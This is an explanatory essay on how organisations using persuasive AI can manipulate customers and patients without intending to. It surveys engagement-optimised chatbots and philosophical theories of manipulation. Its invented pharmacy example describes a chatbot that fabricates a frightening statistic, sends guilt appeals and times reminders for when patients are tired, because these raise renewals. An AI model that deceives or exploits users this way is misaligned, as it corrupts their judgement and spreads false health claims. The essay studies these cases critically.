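# Unintended manipulation by organisations that use persuasive AI

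## How organisations use AI to persuade customers and patients

Persuasive AI is AI that an organisation uses to change what people believe or do, by choosing messages, writing them or holding a conversation. Online shops use it to turn visitors into buyers, pharmacies to remind patients about their medicines, and app companies to bring users back the next day. Much of this persuasion is welcome. People sign up for coaching and weight-management services because they want somebody to push them, as El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*.

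Persuasive AI systems can also manipulate people, which means influencing them by bypassing or exploiting their judgement instead of informing it. Some organisations do this on purpose. The harder case is unintended manipulation, where an organisation means to influence people but not to manipulate them. Whether that happens depends a good deal on how companies and health services build these systems and what they count as success.

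### Onboarding, adherence and engagement

Onboarding covers the steps that turn a visitor into a registered or paying user, including consent requests and the first purchase. From May to September 2026, a trial tested a sales chatbot called Javo on 100 websites that sold goods and services such as sofas, hotel rooms and language courses. Tannenbaum, who founded the company that makes Javo, describes the trial in *Selling in the Wild* (2026). Software randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors to Javo, a chatbot built on a general-purpose model, human sales staff (on some of the sites), or no chat agent. On product pages, Javo showed one greeting after 25 seconds and disclosed that it was an AI. Revenue per visitor was 10.0% higher with Javo than with no agent (95% confidence interval 5.1 to 14.9), although only about 8% of the visitors who could talk to Javo typed a message. The revenue figure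 includes purchases by returning customers, so it measures sales in general, not only first purchases.

Adherence is how far a patient follows an agreed treatment, such as taking medicines or doing exercises. Poor adherence is common. Roughly half of patients with serious mental illness don't take their medication as agreed, according to *Digital Adherence Technologies Show Promise for Patients With Serious Mental Illness* (Nathan, 2026). CVS Health, the American pharmacy and insurance company, is trying to help its customers with an assistant called Health100. In July 2026 its chief executive said a small test group would use it first, with wider access later in the year, according to Axios' *CVS wants to become the AI front door to health care* (2026). He gave the example of a diabetic patient who gets a warning that their blood sugar is rising and a reminder to refill their insulin before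 a trip.

Meta offers AI characters that people can chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company improved them over 15 generations of models, with the stated goal of increasing engagement, meaning how often, how long and how intensively people use a product. Seven of the eight versions released between July 2024 and April 2025 did better than the version they were tested against, by as much as 19.4% on the team's measure of how deeply people engage.

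In practice the uses overlap. Health100, which CVS promises will be an "always-on personal healthcare partner", is supposed to help patients keep up with their treatment. Fierce Healthcare's *CVS unveils Health 100, its new Google-powered consumer engagement platform* also presents it as a way to engage customers.

Most of these products involve a provider, the firm that develops the AI system, and a deployer, the organisation that uses it with its own customers or patients. For Health100, Google is a provider and CVS is the deployer. Meta is both provider and deployer of its characters. A deployer can substantially change how a bought-in system behaves. One American health system uses a platform from Avaamo to run Livi, a chatbot that answers patients' questions and refills prescriptions. *Development and Health System Deployment of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Chatbot Intervention*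 describes how a clinical team there extended Livi to give advice on preventing falls. The team limited this advice to replies it had reviewed, because answers that the system composed itself could include invented facts.

### Language models and training on feedback

A language model is a computer program that calculates which words are likely to come next in a text. By doing this repeatedly, it can write a reminder or keep up a conversation. It gets this ability from pre-training, in which engineers run the program over enormous amounts of text and adjust its internal numbers to improve its guesses. After pre-training, the model is good at continuing text but not much use for a particular job, so developers add a second stage, called post-training.

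One common kind of post-training uses feedback from people, who look at two answers and mark the better one. Developers use many such comparisons to train a separate program, the reward model, to score any answer. They then adjust the language model so that it produces high-scoring answers more often, without anyone having to spell out what makes an answer good.

People can give a model feedback without knowing it. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's ad-writing model on clicks. They took past advertisements that differed only in their wording, marked the one with the higher click rate as the preferred text, and used those pairs to build a reward model. The reward model then scored ads written by the language model, which learned to write ads that scored well. The team also penalised the language model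 for drifting too far from its earlier version and for writing long ads, because its ads tended to be too long. In a ten-week test with nearly 35,000 advertisers, those who had the click-trained model got 6.7% more clicks per view than those whose model had only learned to imitate good ads. Advertisers could still edit or ignore the model's suggestions.

Instead of a language model, an organisation can use a message selector, an algorithm that picks from a stock of prepared messages and gradually favours those that work. *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* (Hofer, Song and Islambouli, 2026) tested both approaches, and mixtures of them, by sending 54 people daily messages about exercise for four weeks. Participants found the messages no more helpful when a selector chose the motivational technique than when a language model chose freely. However, the language model choosing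 freely relied heavily on a single technique, while the selector kept trying others. Staff can read every message a patient might receive only if the messages are prepared in advance.

### From a goal to a message on somebody's phone

A team building persuasive AI usually starts with a goal that is hard to measure, such as better mental health or customers who are glad they bought. It therefore picks a proxy metric, a measurable quantity such as clicks, refills or session length that stands in for the goal. Jiang and colleagues, for example, report that they trained their model on clicks because purchases, which the advertiser wants, are too rare to learn from easily.

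Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, chose to optimise Ash, a mental health chatbot made by the company Slingshot AI, for the share of users who come back the next day. They decided against symptom questionnaires because these burden users and many people stop filling them in, whereas the system logs return visits automatically. They argued that return visits were an adequate proxy because Ash users who engaged more had shown more improvement on a standard depression questionnaire, and because a chatbot cannot help people who abandon it. But the correlation between engagement and improvement may arise because people who are getting better are more likely to keep using the app.

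Once the metric is fixed, AI agents search recent conversations for patterns associated with users leaving or returning, then propose changes to the prompt, the standing instructions for how the language model should behave. Clinicians review the proposals, and one to three go on to an A/B test, which shows two or more versions to randomly chosen users to find which scores best on the metric. Slingshot's tests lasted about 48 hours. The team first rejected any version that did worse on its checks for safety and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). It then adopted the remaining version with the biggest gain in next-day returns and repeated the process.

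After eight rounds, returns were up by an estimated 13.2%. Compounding the measured gains would give 29.4%, but Zhu and colleagues corrected for luck, which often helps a version win a noisy test. Only two of the eight rounds individually showed a statistically convincing gain, and the rule for adopting a version did not require one.

Ash improves through new instructions, whereas Meta retrains the model behind its characters on conversations from the previous release. Hired annotators compare replies, and their preferences supply the main reward. Nie and colleagues also used another model, which predicts whether a user will write back within ten minutes, to help choose training examples, so users' responses to one version influence the next.

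People can end up playing a fairly small part in choosing the words. *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (Lee, Samson and colleagues, 2026) describes another Meta project, which sent 50 versions of a promotional email to 5.1 million people. Staff wrote ten of them, and a language model reworked those into the other forty. The model was instructed to improve on the engagement metric by trying different angles, tones and hooks, while keeping about the same length. People reviewed the emails before launch. The test then automatically sent more traffic to the versions that people opened more often. The best AI email had an open rate 45.1% higher than that of the best human one, and AI wrote all of the top six. A second model, trained on past experiments to predict winners, had given its highest score to an email that finished 43rd. Lee and colleagues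 did not report whether the people who opened the winning email bought anything.

Managers choose the goal, a product team chooses the metric, and reviewers can reject messages they dislike. Long before that, the provider decided what the underlying model can do and what it will refuse. But thousands of recipients, rather than any employee, together pick the winning sentence by opening or clicking, and none of them know they are doing so.

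### When the push is welcome

The practice is not suspect in itself, because many people intend to do something but forget or put it off, and a well-timed message helps them. A trial in Catalonia's bowel-cancer screening programme sent texts to people who had asked for a home test kit but not returned it within 14 days. Of those who got the text, 64.2% completed the kit, compared with 53.7% of those who did not get it. A separate trial there replaced letters with texts for everyone who had not initially responded, but participation did not improve and the organisers stopped it early. *Harnessing conversational generative artificial intelligence and natural language processing*, which describes both trials, concludes that a reminder can prompt action when people are already motivated.

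AI versions have also had some encouraging results, mostly in small studies. *Digital interventions in medication adherence*, a review, describes a trial in which adherence to insulin was 32.7% higher among people with type 2 diabetes who had a talking assistant. In another trial, with only 28 stroke patients, everyone with an AI app kept to their medication, compared with half of those without it.

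An AI can use conversation to explain and encourage. *Bloom* (Jörke, Chung and colleagues, 2026) compared an exercise app that had an AI coach with the same app without one, in a four-week study of 54 people. Users of the coach enjoyed exercise more, believed more strongly that it was good for them and were kinder to themselves when they missed a goal. Both groups became more active, and the coach gave no visible advantage, though a study of this size could easily miss a modest one. People with the coach also spent more than five times as long in the app. A company that judged the coach by time in the app would therefore have considered it a great success, even though it made no visible difference to how much people exercised.

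### The refill assistant

The following invented example illustrates the argument in different settings. A pharmacy chain notices that many patients with long-term prescriptions run out of tablets before they renew. Its pharmacists worry about strokes and hospital admissions that timely refills might prevent. The chain buys access to a language model and uses it to set up a chatbot, called the refill assistant, that writes its own reminders and answers patients who reply.

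| Step | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Patients do not run out of medicine they need | The pharmacy's managers and pharmacists |
| Proxy metric | The team counts renewals within seven days of a reminder | The pharmacy's product team |
| Writing | The language model composes each message | The provider, through the model's training, and the pharmacy, through its instructions |
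| A/B test | Randomly chosen patients get one style of reminder or another | The team sets the rule, and patients' renewals settle the result |
| Deployment | The style with more renewals goes to everybody | A product manager at the pharmacy |
| Retraining | Messages that led to renewals become examples for the next version | The pharmacy and the provider, who agreed on the procedure in advance |

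The team instructs the chatbot to be friendly and accurate, and a pharmacist checks a sample of its messages for medical errors every week. Nobody asks it to use pressure, guilt or fear. The pharmacy earns money on each renewal, but the people who built the chatbot sincerely think of it as a health project.

From 2007 to 2014, Liesl Yearsley ran Cognea, whose platform let other firms build chatbots. In MIT Technology Review's *We Need to Talk About the Power of AI to Manipulate Humans*, she recalls that its agents could double a client's sales or extend a user's conversations from a few seconds to an hour or more a day. She wrote that the giant technology companies "do not have bad intentions" and attributed the danger to the commercial forces that reward them for traffic and consumption.

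At the pharmacy, renewals go up month after month. The dashboard does not show whether patients took the tablets, whether they still needed them, or what in the messages made them renew. Something could therefore be going wrong even if everyone involved means well.

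## Persuasion, nudging, deception and manipulation told apart

Suppose the pharmacy's staff read through what the refill assistant has been sending and stop at four messages, all of which raised renewals.

- The late reminder: "Your blood pressure tablets run out on Friday. Reply YES to renew." This is true. The assistant sends it at half past ten at night, when patients are tired and ask fewer questions.
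- Automatic enrolment: "We now renew your tablets automatically. Reply STOP to opt out."
- The guilt appeal: "Your family is counting on you. Don't let them down by running out again." Any patient can see what it is meant to achieve.
- The invented statistic: "Nine out of ten patients who renew late are in hospital within a year." The chatbot made this up. A patient believes it and renews, and the tablets prevent a stroke.

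Whether these are manipulation depends on what the word means, and on how manipulation differs from several things that resemble it.

### Persuasion, coercion, nudges and deception

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) describes two ways to influence a decision: changing the options a person has, or changing how the person understands them. In its example, the manager of a car dealership wants her sales team to work late in summer. She persuades them if she argues that longer hours will bring more commission, or if she openly offers overtime pay. She coerces them if she makes a threat so serious that they have no acceptable alternative. Coercion removes the choice but leaves people's judgement intact, because they know what is happening and why they are giving in. A pharmacy would come close to coercion if it were the only one within reach and refused to serve anybody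 who declined automatic renewals, but none of the four messages involves pressure of that kind.

Susser and colleagues use "persuasion" only for giving people reasons they can weigh, which others call rational persuasion. El-Sayed and colleagues use it for any influence on beliefs or actions that a person could in theory resist, including manipulation. The term "persuasive AI" is based on the wider sense.

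A nudge is a change in how a choice is presented that predictably alters behaviour without forbidding any option or significantly changing people's economic incentives. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein coined the term, and one of their examples is a cafeteria that puts certain foods at eye level. Some nudges give people information, as nutrition labels do, while others depend on quirks in how people think. For example, patients seem more willing to have an operation if the surgeon mentions a 90% survival rate instead of a 10% death rate.

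Defenders of nudging point out that the surgeon has to present the figure one way or the other. The philosopher Robert Noggle replies in his survey *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised 2026) that passengers on a crowded train can't help bumping into each other, but that doesn't entitle one of them to push a rival out of the door.

Deceiving people means causing them to hold false beliefs. A lie is a false assertion, whether or not anyone believes it, and true statements can deceive too. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of telling someone about recent plane crashes to stop them boarding a flight. Most definitions also require the deceiver to intend the false belief, so it is debatable whether a chatbot that invents a statistic is deceiving anyone, although a user who believes it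 is misinformed either way.

A deceptive pattern, also called a dark pattern, is a design that steers users against their interests or intentions. A shop might advertise a price at which it does not sell the product, or make a subscription easy to start and hard to cancel. The second practice need not involve any false statements. The same feature can be a harmless nudge or a deceptive pattern depending on its design. Automatic enrolment, for example, becomes a deceptive pattern if patients can leave only by phoning during office hours.

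### What makes influence manipulative

Noggle sorts most theories of manipulation into three families, which treat it as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure.

Defining manipulation as influence that bypasses reason makes the category either too narrow or far too broad. The definition is attractive because manipulation looks like the opposite of rational persuasion. Taken literally, it fits subliminal advertising as popularly imagined, where a hidden message makes you buy a drink without thinking about it, but it leaves out nagging and nearly every other everyday tactic. Loosening it to cover every non-rational influence would also take in graphic warnings about smoking and dressing up for a job interview.

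Some philosophers therefore identify manipulation by damage to reasoning instead. Massimo Renzo argues that manipulators interfere with people's efforts to respond to their reasons, so that those people do the wrong thing, or the right thing for the wrong reason. This approach is more promising, though it still requires deciding which reasons count, since a person's moral and self-interested reasons can conflict.

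Trickery accounts of manipulation extend the idea of deception beyond beliefs. In Noggle's 1996 version, manipulators try to make people fall short of three standards: beliefs should be true, attention should go to what matters, and emotions should suit the situation. Philosophers disagree about whether the manipulator must know that the belief or emotion is faulty. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) points out that this question is awkward for AI systems, because people generally think such systems lack intentions.

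Pressure accounts of manipulation cover cases that involve no trickery. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King described a doctor who makes clear that he or she will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced that the drug is the best course but takes it to stay on good terms with the doctor. The doctor has attached a penalty to refusing, but not one severe enough to amount to coercion.

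Most writers who discuss pressure treat it as one of several forms of manipulation. The simplest definition that covers them all is that manipulation is trickery or pressure, but this does not explain why two such different things share a name. Noggle has more recently argued that both work by inducing mistakes. Trickery produces a faulty belief or emotion, and pressure gets people to act against their own better judgement. Shlomo Cohen doubts that any strict definition is possible. He treats manipulation as a matter of degree, with a loose set of typical features, none of them essential.

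Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence. In their example, a martini lover who ought not to drink has two groups of friends. One group parades fine martinis in front of her. The other secretly agrees to post articles about alcohol and weight gain where she will see them, and she decides not to drink. They argue that only the second group manipulates her, even though it leads her to a better decision, because she could take the first group's efforts into account when deciding but did not know about the second group's. Manipulators usually exploit weaknesses such as cognitive biases or strong emotions, and targeting a particular person's weaknesses makes the manipulation worse, but neither is required for an influence to be manipulative. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, experts often hold a similar view, that manipulation is influence without the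 person's full awareness or understanding.

El-Sayed and colleagues define rationally persuasive and manipulative output from generative AI. Both are likely to change or reinforce what people believe, prefer or do. Rationally persuasive output does this with relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulative output exploits biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresents information, in ways likely to damage people's autonomy or the quality of their decisions. By using the word "likely", the definitions focus on the probable effect rather than anyone's purpose. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) build on this work in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, but they describe manipulation as deliberately getting round people's capacity to reason.

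El-Sayed and colleagues admit that the division is hard to maintain in practice. A fitness coach may cite good evidence for exercise and shame clients about their bodies in the same session.

Carroll and colleagues identify four dimensions that a definition of manipulation could include, but they do not propose a single definition. The dimensions are incentives (whether training rewards a system for changing people), intent (whether the system reliably acts on those incentives), covertness and harm. Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how an AI system is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires covertness, but they are less sure that it requires harm.

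### The accounts applied to the four messages

The table applies six of these accounts to the refill assistant. The last row uses only two of the four axes, covertness and harm, and requires both.

| Account | Late reminder | Automatic enrolment | Guilt appeal | Invented statistic with a good result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason, taken literally | No | Close to it, for patients who never read the notice | No | No |
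| Trickery | Doubtful | No, if the notice is clear | Yes, if the guilt is excessive | Yes |
| Pressure | No | Only if opting out is a struggle | Yes | No |
| Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | Yes, if patients don't know why it comes at night | No, if patients understand the arrangement | No | Yes |
| Exploiting biases or misrepresenting (El-Sayed and colleagues) | Yes, if tiredness makes decisions worse | Depends on the design | Yes | Yes |
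| Covert and harmful | Only if the patient ends up worse off | No, if patients understand the arrangement | No | No |

Nothing is wrong with the wording of the late reminder, so any objection has to be about its timing. El-Sayed and colleagues list timing among the factors that affect how easily people are persuaded, and a tired patient may well agree to whatever the message suggests. The case for calling this manipulation is weaker on a trickery account, because the reminder creates no false belief. It would count as manipulation only if that account were extended as Michael Cholbi suggests. He argues that wearing down people's resistance can lead them to form intentions that don't reflect their values.

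Susser and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which Uber urged drivers who were about to stop work to carry on, for instance by telling them they were ten dollars short of a round-looking earnings target. They judged that this was not manipulative, because the messages were neither hidden nor much tailored to individuals. They would worry, though, if Uber secretly timed the messages to arrive when a driver's bills were due. A reminder timed for each patient's weakest hour resembles that second case. But late messages might also do better simply because people are at home with the packet in front of them, which would not be objectionable. The renewal figures would look the same either way.

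Automatic enrolment relies on inertia, because patients who do nothing get their tablets. Uber's app similarly lined up the next ride before drivers had decided whether they wanted one. Susser and colleagues thought that drivers probably felt pressured but not tricked, so they did not consider the feature obviously manipulative. By the same reasoning, automatic enrolment with a clear notice and a one-word opt-out is an ordinary nudge. It would not be one if the notice were in the ninth paragraph of an email about opening hours, because the scheme would then depend on patients missing the notice.

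### The difficulty of the open guilt appeal

Guilt trips are a problem for any theory that requires manipulation to be hidden, because they are a standard example of manipulation, yet the target usually knows what is going on. Susser and colleagues accept that a guilt trip the target recognises is not manipulation. They argue that the target either cannot resist, and is coerced, or can resist, and has merely acted on bad reasons. Carroll and colleagues similarly argue that people who are aware of an influence but don't assent to it are coerced.

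Neither label suits the pharmacy's patient very well. She can ignore the message and suffer nothing worse than an uncomfortable feeling, so it is hardly coercion. Yet "bad reasons" understates what happened if the chatbot appealed to her fear of being a burden because such appeals get results. El-Sayed and colleagues can describe her case more easily, because they distinguish influence that bypasses reason from influence that counters it by stirring up emotions the person is fully conscious of.

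One way to defend the hidden-influence view is to specify what has to be hidden. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, draw on a definition of subliminal techniques under which a person may be unaware of the attempt to influence them, of how it works, or of its effect on their decision. The patient notices the attempt and probably understands how guilt works, but she may underestimate its effect on her. She is also unlikely to know that the sentence did better than several gentler ones in a test on thousands of other patients.

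Sunstein objects that this could go on for ever, and asks whether a government that puts frightening pictures on cigarette packets must also explain the psychology of fear. Susser and colleagues reply that people get by on reliable assumptions, and that an influence is hidden when it violates those assumptions. Smokers correctly assume that health officials want to put them off smoking. If the alcohol industry had bribed officials to introduce the pictures so that smokers would take up drinking instead, smokers who found out would rightly feel manipulated.

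A patient might likewise assume that a pharmacist thought the guilt appeal appropriate for her, when no person chose it. That false assumption would make the influence hidden after all. But almost everything an optimised system sends would then count as hidden influence, including the politest reminder, because hardly any patients know how the system selects its messages. A human pharmacist who wrote the identical sentence and meant it, on the other hand, would count as hiding nothing. The objection to the message seems to lie in what it does to the patient, whoever or whatever chose it.

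Covertness is hard to measure. Researchers can ask people whether they noticed an influence, but people may misunderstand how a system works, and the question may prompt them to say yes. Carroll and colleagues suggest measuring how well people understand the system instead, which is only a rough substitute. Franklin and colleagues conclude that covertness is a useful indicator of manipulation, but that guilt trips show the danger of relying on it.

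This disagreement affects what researchers count as manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues looked for eight manipulative cues in AI-written replies about public policy, and appeals to guilt were among the three most common. Many of those appeals would not count as manipulation on a strict hidden-influence account, which requires the influence to be hidden.

### The beneficial lie and the problem of the baseline

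Few philosophers would deny that the invented statistic is manipulation, even though it may have saved the patient's life, which suggests that manipulation doesn't have to harm people. Noggle observes that people still argue about whether well-meant nudges are manipulative even when everyone agrees that they help, which would make no sense if helping someone ruled out manipulating them.

Even whether the lie harmed her is hard to decide, because the answer depends on what the lie is compared with. Carroll and colleagues cite a definition by Richens and co-authors, on which an action harms a person if she would have been better off, on balance, without it. "Without it" could mean with no message or with a plain, true reminder instead. Suppose the patient renews on the day she reads the invented statistic. With no message, she would have forgotten her tablets for three weeks and had the stroke,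 so the lie did her a great deal of good. With a true reminder, she would have renewed two days later and been just as healthy, so the lie gained her nothing and left her frightened and misinformed.

Researchers who study recommender systems, which choose what people see online, have the same problem. They can compare people with how they were at the start, but people change anyway, often for the better, as when they read the news and learn something. They can also estimate how people would have changed without the system, but then they have to decide what would have replaced it: a competitor's system, random recommendations or no platform at all. The natural course of events is also not necessarily good. For example, patients left to themselves often gradually stop following their treatment, and few people would consider that the standard to protect.

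Some researchers avoid these judgements by treating all intentional influence as manipulation, harmful or not. But Carroll and colleagues point out that software that puts maths exercises in a helpful order would then count as manipulative, since its whole purpose is to change what students believe.

El-Sayed and colleagues deal with the beneficial lie by separating outcome harm, which comes from what people end up believing or doing, from process harm, which is damage to their autonomy or reasoning along the way. They hold that manipulation always causes process harm, so on their view the patient suffered process harm but no outcome harm. This describes her situation well, but harm then cannot help anyone decide whether a message is manipulative, because the process harm follows from the manipulation.

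It is clearer to ask separately whether something is manipulation and, if so, whether it is wrong. Noggle does this, and so does *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) in its classification of emotional manipulation by AI. The invented statistic can then be manipulation whatever happened to the patient's health. Her health matters to the second question, as does the fact that a plain reminder would have worked. On a common view, there is always some moral reason against manipulating people, which a large enough benefit can outweigh, but it is still better to use an honest method where one would work.

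### A working definition

The definition used so far still holds, that manipulation is influence that works by getting round or exploiting a person's judgement instead of informing it. Automatic enrolment gets round patients' judgement if it depends on them not noticing, and the late reminder exploits it in so far as it succeeds because they are tired. The guilt appeal is manipulative if it produces more guilt than the situation deserves. The invented statistic is manipulative because it corrupts the patient's reasoning, even though she was right to renew. Covertness and harm are important warning signs and reasons to object, but manipulation requires neither. It doesn't require intent either, though many philosophers, including Susser and colleagues, would dispute this.

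The definition is vague in several places. It gives no rule for how much guilt or fear a late renewal deserves, and a message that both informs and exploits, like the fitness coach's advice, can only be called more or less manipulative. The word "works" is also a problem because, as Susser and colleagues note, strictly speaking nobody has been manipulated unless the attempt succeeds. They therefore also speak of manipulative practices, meaning strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. A pharmacy needs this second concept because it sends the same words to thousands of people. At half past ten, its reminder may reach one patient who is wide awake and glad of it, and another who is too tired to remember that her doctor told her to stop taking the tablets. The definition does not specify how many patients like her it takes to make the reminder a manipulative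 practice.

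## Whether an organisation can manipulate without intending to

Leaving intent out of the definition needs some defence, because people usually think of manipulation as deliberate. Nobody at the pharmacy set out to manipulate anyone, and the refill assistant sent the guilt appeal because that message got more renewals. If manipulation requires intent, the pharmacy has at worst sent some unfortunate messages.

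The staff did intend to influence patients, but that is different from intending to manipulate them. A father who nags his daughter until she sees a dentist means to change what she does, but he may never have considered whether nagging is a fair way to do it. Everyone on the pharmacy's project wanted patients to renew, but it is much harder to find anyone who meant to achieve this by bypassing patients' judgement.

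### Whose intention counts

The obvious way to tell whether an organisation intended to manipulate is to look at what its employees intended. The product manager wanted more renewals and the pharmacist wanted fewer strokes, but neither wrote the guilt appeal or thought of using guilt.

An organisation can also have aims of its own, which its procedures continue to serve whoever is in post. The pharmacy's rule that everybody gets the version with more renewals would push renewals up even after the manager who wrote it had left. The philosopher Michael Klenk defends this view in *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* (2024), a post on a Cardiff University blog. He argues that an influence is no accident if its function explains it, even when nobody intended it. His example in *Rethinking Manipulation* (2024) is a subscription that is hard to cancel. The function of the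 difficulty is to lock customers in, which explains the design whether or not anyone at the company intended it. By the same reasoning, the pharmacy as an organisation aims to raise renewals, but none of its procedures has the function of causing guilt.

*Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) describes a Singapore case in which trading programs had made deals at about 250 times the going rate, and the court had to decide whose state of mind mattered. The court looked at what the programmer knew when he wrote the program, because the program always did the same thing with the same input. That approach doesn't help much with the refill assistant, because no programmer chose the guilt appeal. If anyone or anything intended it, it was most likely the AI system itself.

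### Testing an AI system for intent

Carroll and colleagues say that a system intends a behaviour if it makes sense to see the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. They add that this definition implies nothing about the system's moral status, and they review several ways of testing for intent.

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) offers one definition of intention, which separates intentional actions from intended effects. An agent performs an action intentionally if it had alternatives and expected none of them to turn out better by its own standards. Roughly, it also intended a particular effect if it would have had no reason to prefer that action had the effect been certain to happen anyway.

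Suppose that out of every 100 patients, 40 renew whichever message they get, six renew only if they feel guilty, and 54 don't renew at all. The guilt appeal then gets 46 renewals and a plain reminder gets 40. Assume that the refill assistant "wants" renewals and nothing else, and that it knows these figures. It sends the guilt appeal intentionally, because it could have sent the plain reminder and expected that to do worse. The test then takes its effects one at a time:

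- Renewals: if 46 patients were going to renew regardless, the plain reminder would do just as well. The assistant therefore intended the renewals.
- Guilt: if patients were somehow going to feel just as guilty after a plain reminder, that would also get 46 renewals. The assistant therefore intended the guilt too, as a means.
- Worry: some patients lie awake that night, which makes no difference to whether they renew. If they were going to lie awake anyway, the guilt appeal would still beat the plain reminder by six. The worry is therefore an unintended side effect.

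The test can show that the assistant intended to cause guilt only if the assistant has an internal model in which guilt leads to renewals. A large language model may well have one, since it has learned from a great deal of writing about guilty people. A simple message selector that counts renewals has no such model, so the test cannot show that it intended to cause guilt, even if it sends the same sentence. Carroll and colleagues point out that these internal models are often implicit and hard to access, which makes the test difficult to apply to a real system.

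Ashton's most basic test for intent requires that the system has alternatives, can observe when the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from the result. The pharmacy's records show renewals but not feelings, so by this test the assistant probably did not intend the guilt. It may not even have intended the renewals, because some learning algorithms never explicitly predict the results of their actions.

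The tests also differ from the law on side effects. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proposes that a system intends only the results it desires, which excludes side effects. Ashton thinks algorithms are most likely to do harm through side effects, and notes that criminal law often treats a virtually certain side effect much like an intended one. His example is someone who blows up an aircraft for the insurance money without wanting to kill the passengers.

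Carroll and colleagues also suggest adapting an idea from Kenton and co-authors, who define agents roughly as systems that would behave differently if their actions affected the world differently. If patients became immune to guilt overnight, the chatbot would keep sending the guilt appeal until the next A/B test, when the pharmacy would drop it. The whole arrangement of chatbot, test, dashboard and product manager adapts to renewals, but it keeps no record of guilt.

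These tests firmly support the idea that something at the pharmacy intended to influence patients. But the answer to whether anything intended to manipulate them depends on which test is used and on facts about the system that are hard to check. An argument that doesn't depend on that answer would therefore be useful.

### The argument from carelessness

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

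1. Anyone who sets out to change people's behaviour without caring whether the method engages their reasons acts manipulatively.
2. An organisation that selects messages only by their measured effect does not care whether they engage people's reasons.
3. Such an organisation can therefore manipulate people although nobody in it meant to.

The idea behind the first premise comes from the philosopher Marcia Baron's chapter *The Mens Rea and Moral Status of Manipulation* (2014). Noggle quotes her in his survey for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. She argues that aiming to get other people to do what one wants, and being reckless about how, is enough for manipulation. The manipulator need not be aware of this aim or intend to lead anyone astray.

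Kate Manne supports a similar conclusion with the example of Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives she thinks are neglecting her. The presents look very much like an attempt to make the relatives feel guilty, but Joan doesn't consciously intend that. Her case only partly matches the pharmacy's, because a sceptic could say that Joan unconsciously wants to make her relatives suffer, whereas a pharmacy has no unconscious. Recklessness doesn't fit perfectly either, since it usually means knowingly taking an unreasonable risk, and the pharmacy's team hadn't noticed the risk.

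*(Online) manipulation: sometimes hidden, always careless* (Klenk, 2021) gives two conditions for acting manipulatively, which people can meet without noticing that they are manipulating anyone. The manipulator aims to get somebody to do, think or feel something by a certain method, and disregards whether that method reveals to the person any reasons there may be for doing so. The typical manipulator would have used the method even if it had revealed no reasons, but need not consciously think this.

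Klenk explains in *Interpersonal Manipulation* that a method reveals reasons if it makes people more likely to act on the reasons they have because they recognise those reasons. Both emotion and argument can do this. For example, a patient who is alarmed to read that her tablets run out on Friday has learned something that matters to her decision.

An organisation can care whether people have good reasons to act and still manipulate them. Parents often know that a child has excellent reasons to go to bed, but use whatever gets the child upstairs. Klenk counts this as manipulation, though often permissible. The pharmacy's case is similar. Its staff rightly believe that most patients ought to renew, but they haven't asked whether the messages help patients see why.

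Klenk later replaced "carelessness" with "indifference", because readers took the earlier word to mean that manipulators were lazy. The pharmacy tests carefully whether a message works, by randomising its patients, counting their renewals and comparing the results, but it takes no care over how the message works.

The second premise follows from what an A/B test measures. If a clear explanation and a guilt appeal get the same number of renewals, the test ranks them equally, and if the guilt appeal gets one more, it ranks higher. Klenk proposes asking whether designers would still have used their method if it had not revealed reasons. He applies this to the notifications of Headspace, a meditation app. If the designers would have sent them anyway, to keep people using the app, the notifications are manipulative. (His text has "no" where the answer should be "yes", but his definition leaves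 little doubt about his meaning.) A team that looks only at renewals would have sent the winning message whether or not it revealed reasons.

Acting manipulatively differs from manipulating somebody. Klenk says his definition covers only manipulative action and doesn't explain what it is to be manipulated. If the pharmacy picked "Your tablets run out on Friday" purely because it scored well, he would have to call that a manipulative act, even though the message gives patients a true and relevant fact and doesn't interfere with their judgement. On the definition used here, the message is not manipulation, because it works by informing people.

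The conclusion therefore holds only if at least some of the selected messages work by bypassing or exploiting people's judgement, as the guilt appeal does. How often optimisation produces such messages is an empirical question. The argument shows only that when it does, the organisation cannot defend itself by saying that nobody intended to manipulate.

### Whether intent is part of the concept

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum would reject the first premise. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), they define online manipulation in terms of "targeting and exploiting" people's vulnerabilities, and Carroll and colleagues quote a version that also includes the word "intentionally". Even without that word, targeting and exploiting sound like things people do on purpose. This seems to match ordinary usage, since people don't say that rain manipulates them, even when it leads them to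 buy an umbrella.

The argument from carelessness still requires an aim to influence people, which the weather lacks, and Klenk himself doubts that wholly unintentional influence could be manipulation. It drops the further requirement that the influencer want to mislead or exploit anyone. Young children are a better comparison than the weather because, as Noggle points out, they sometimes behave manipulatively before they are capable of the complicated intentions that some theories require.

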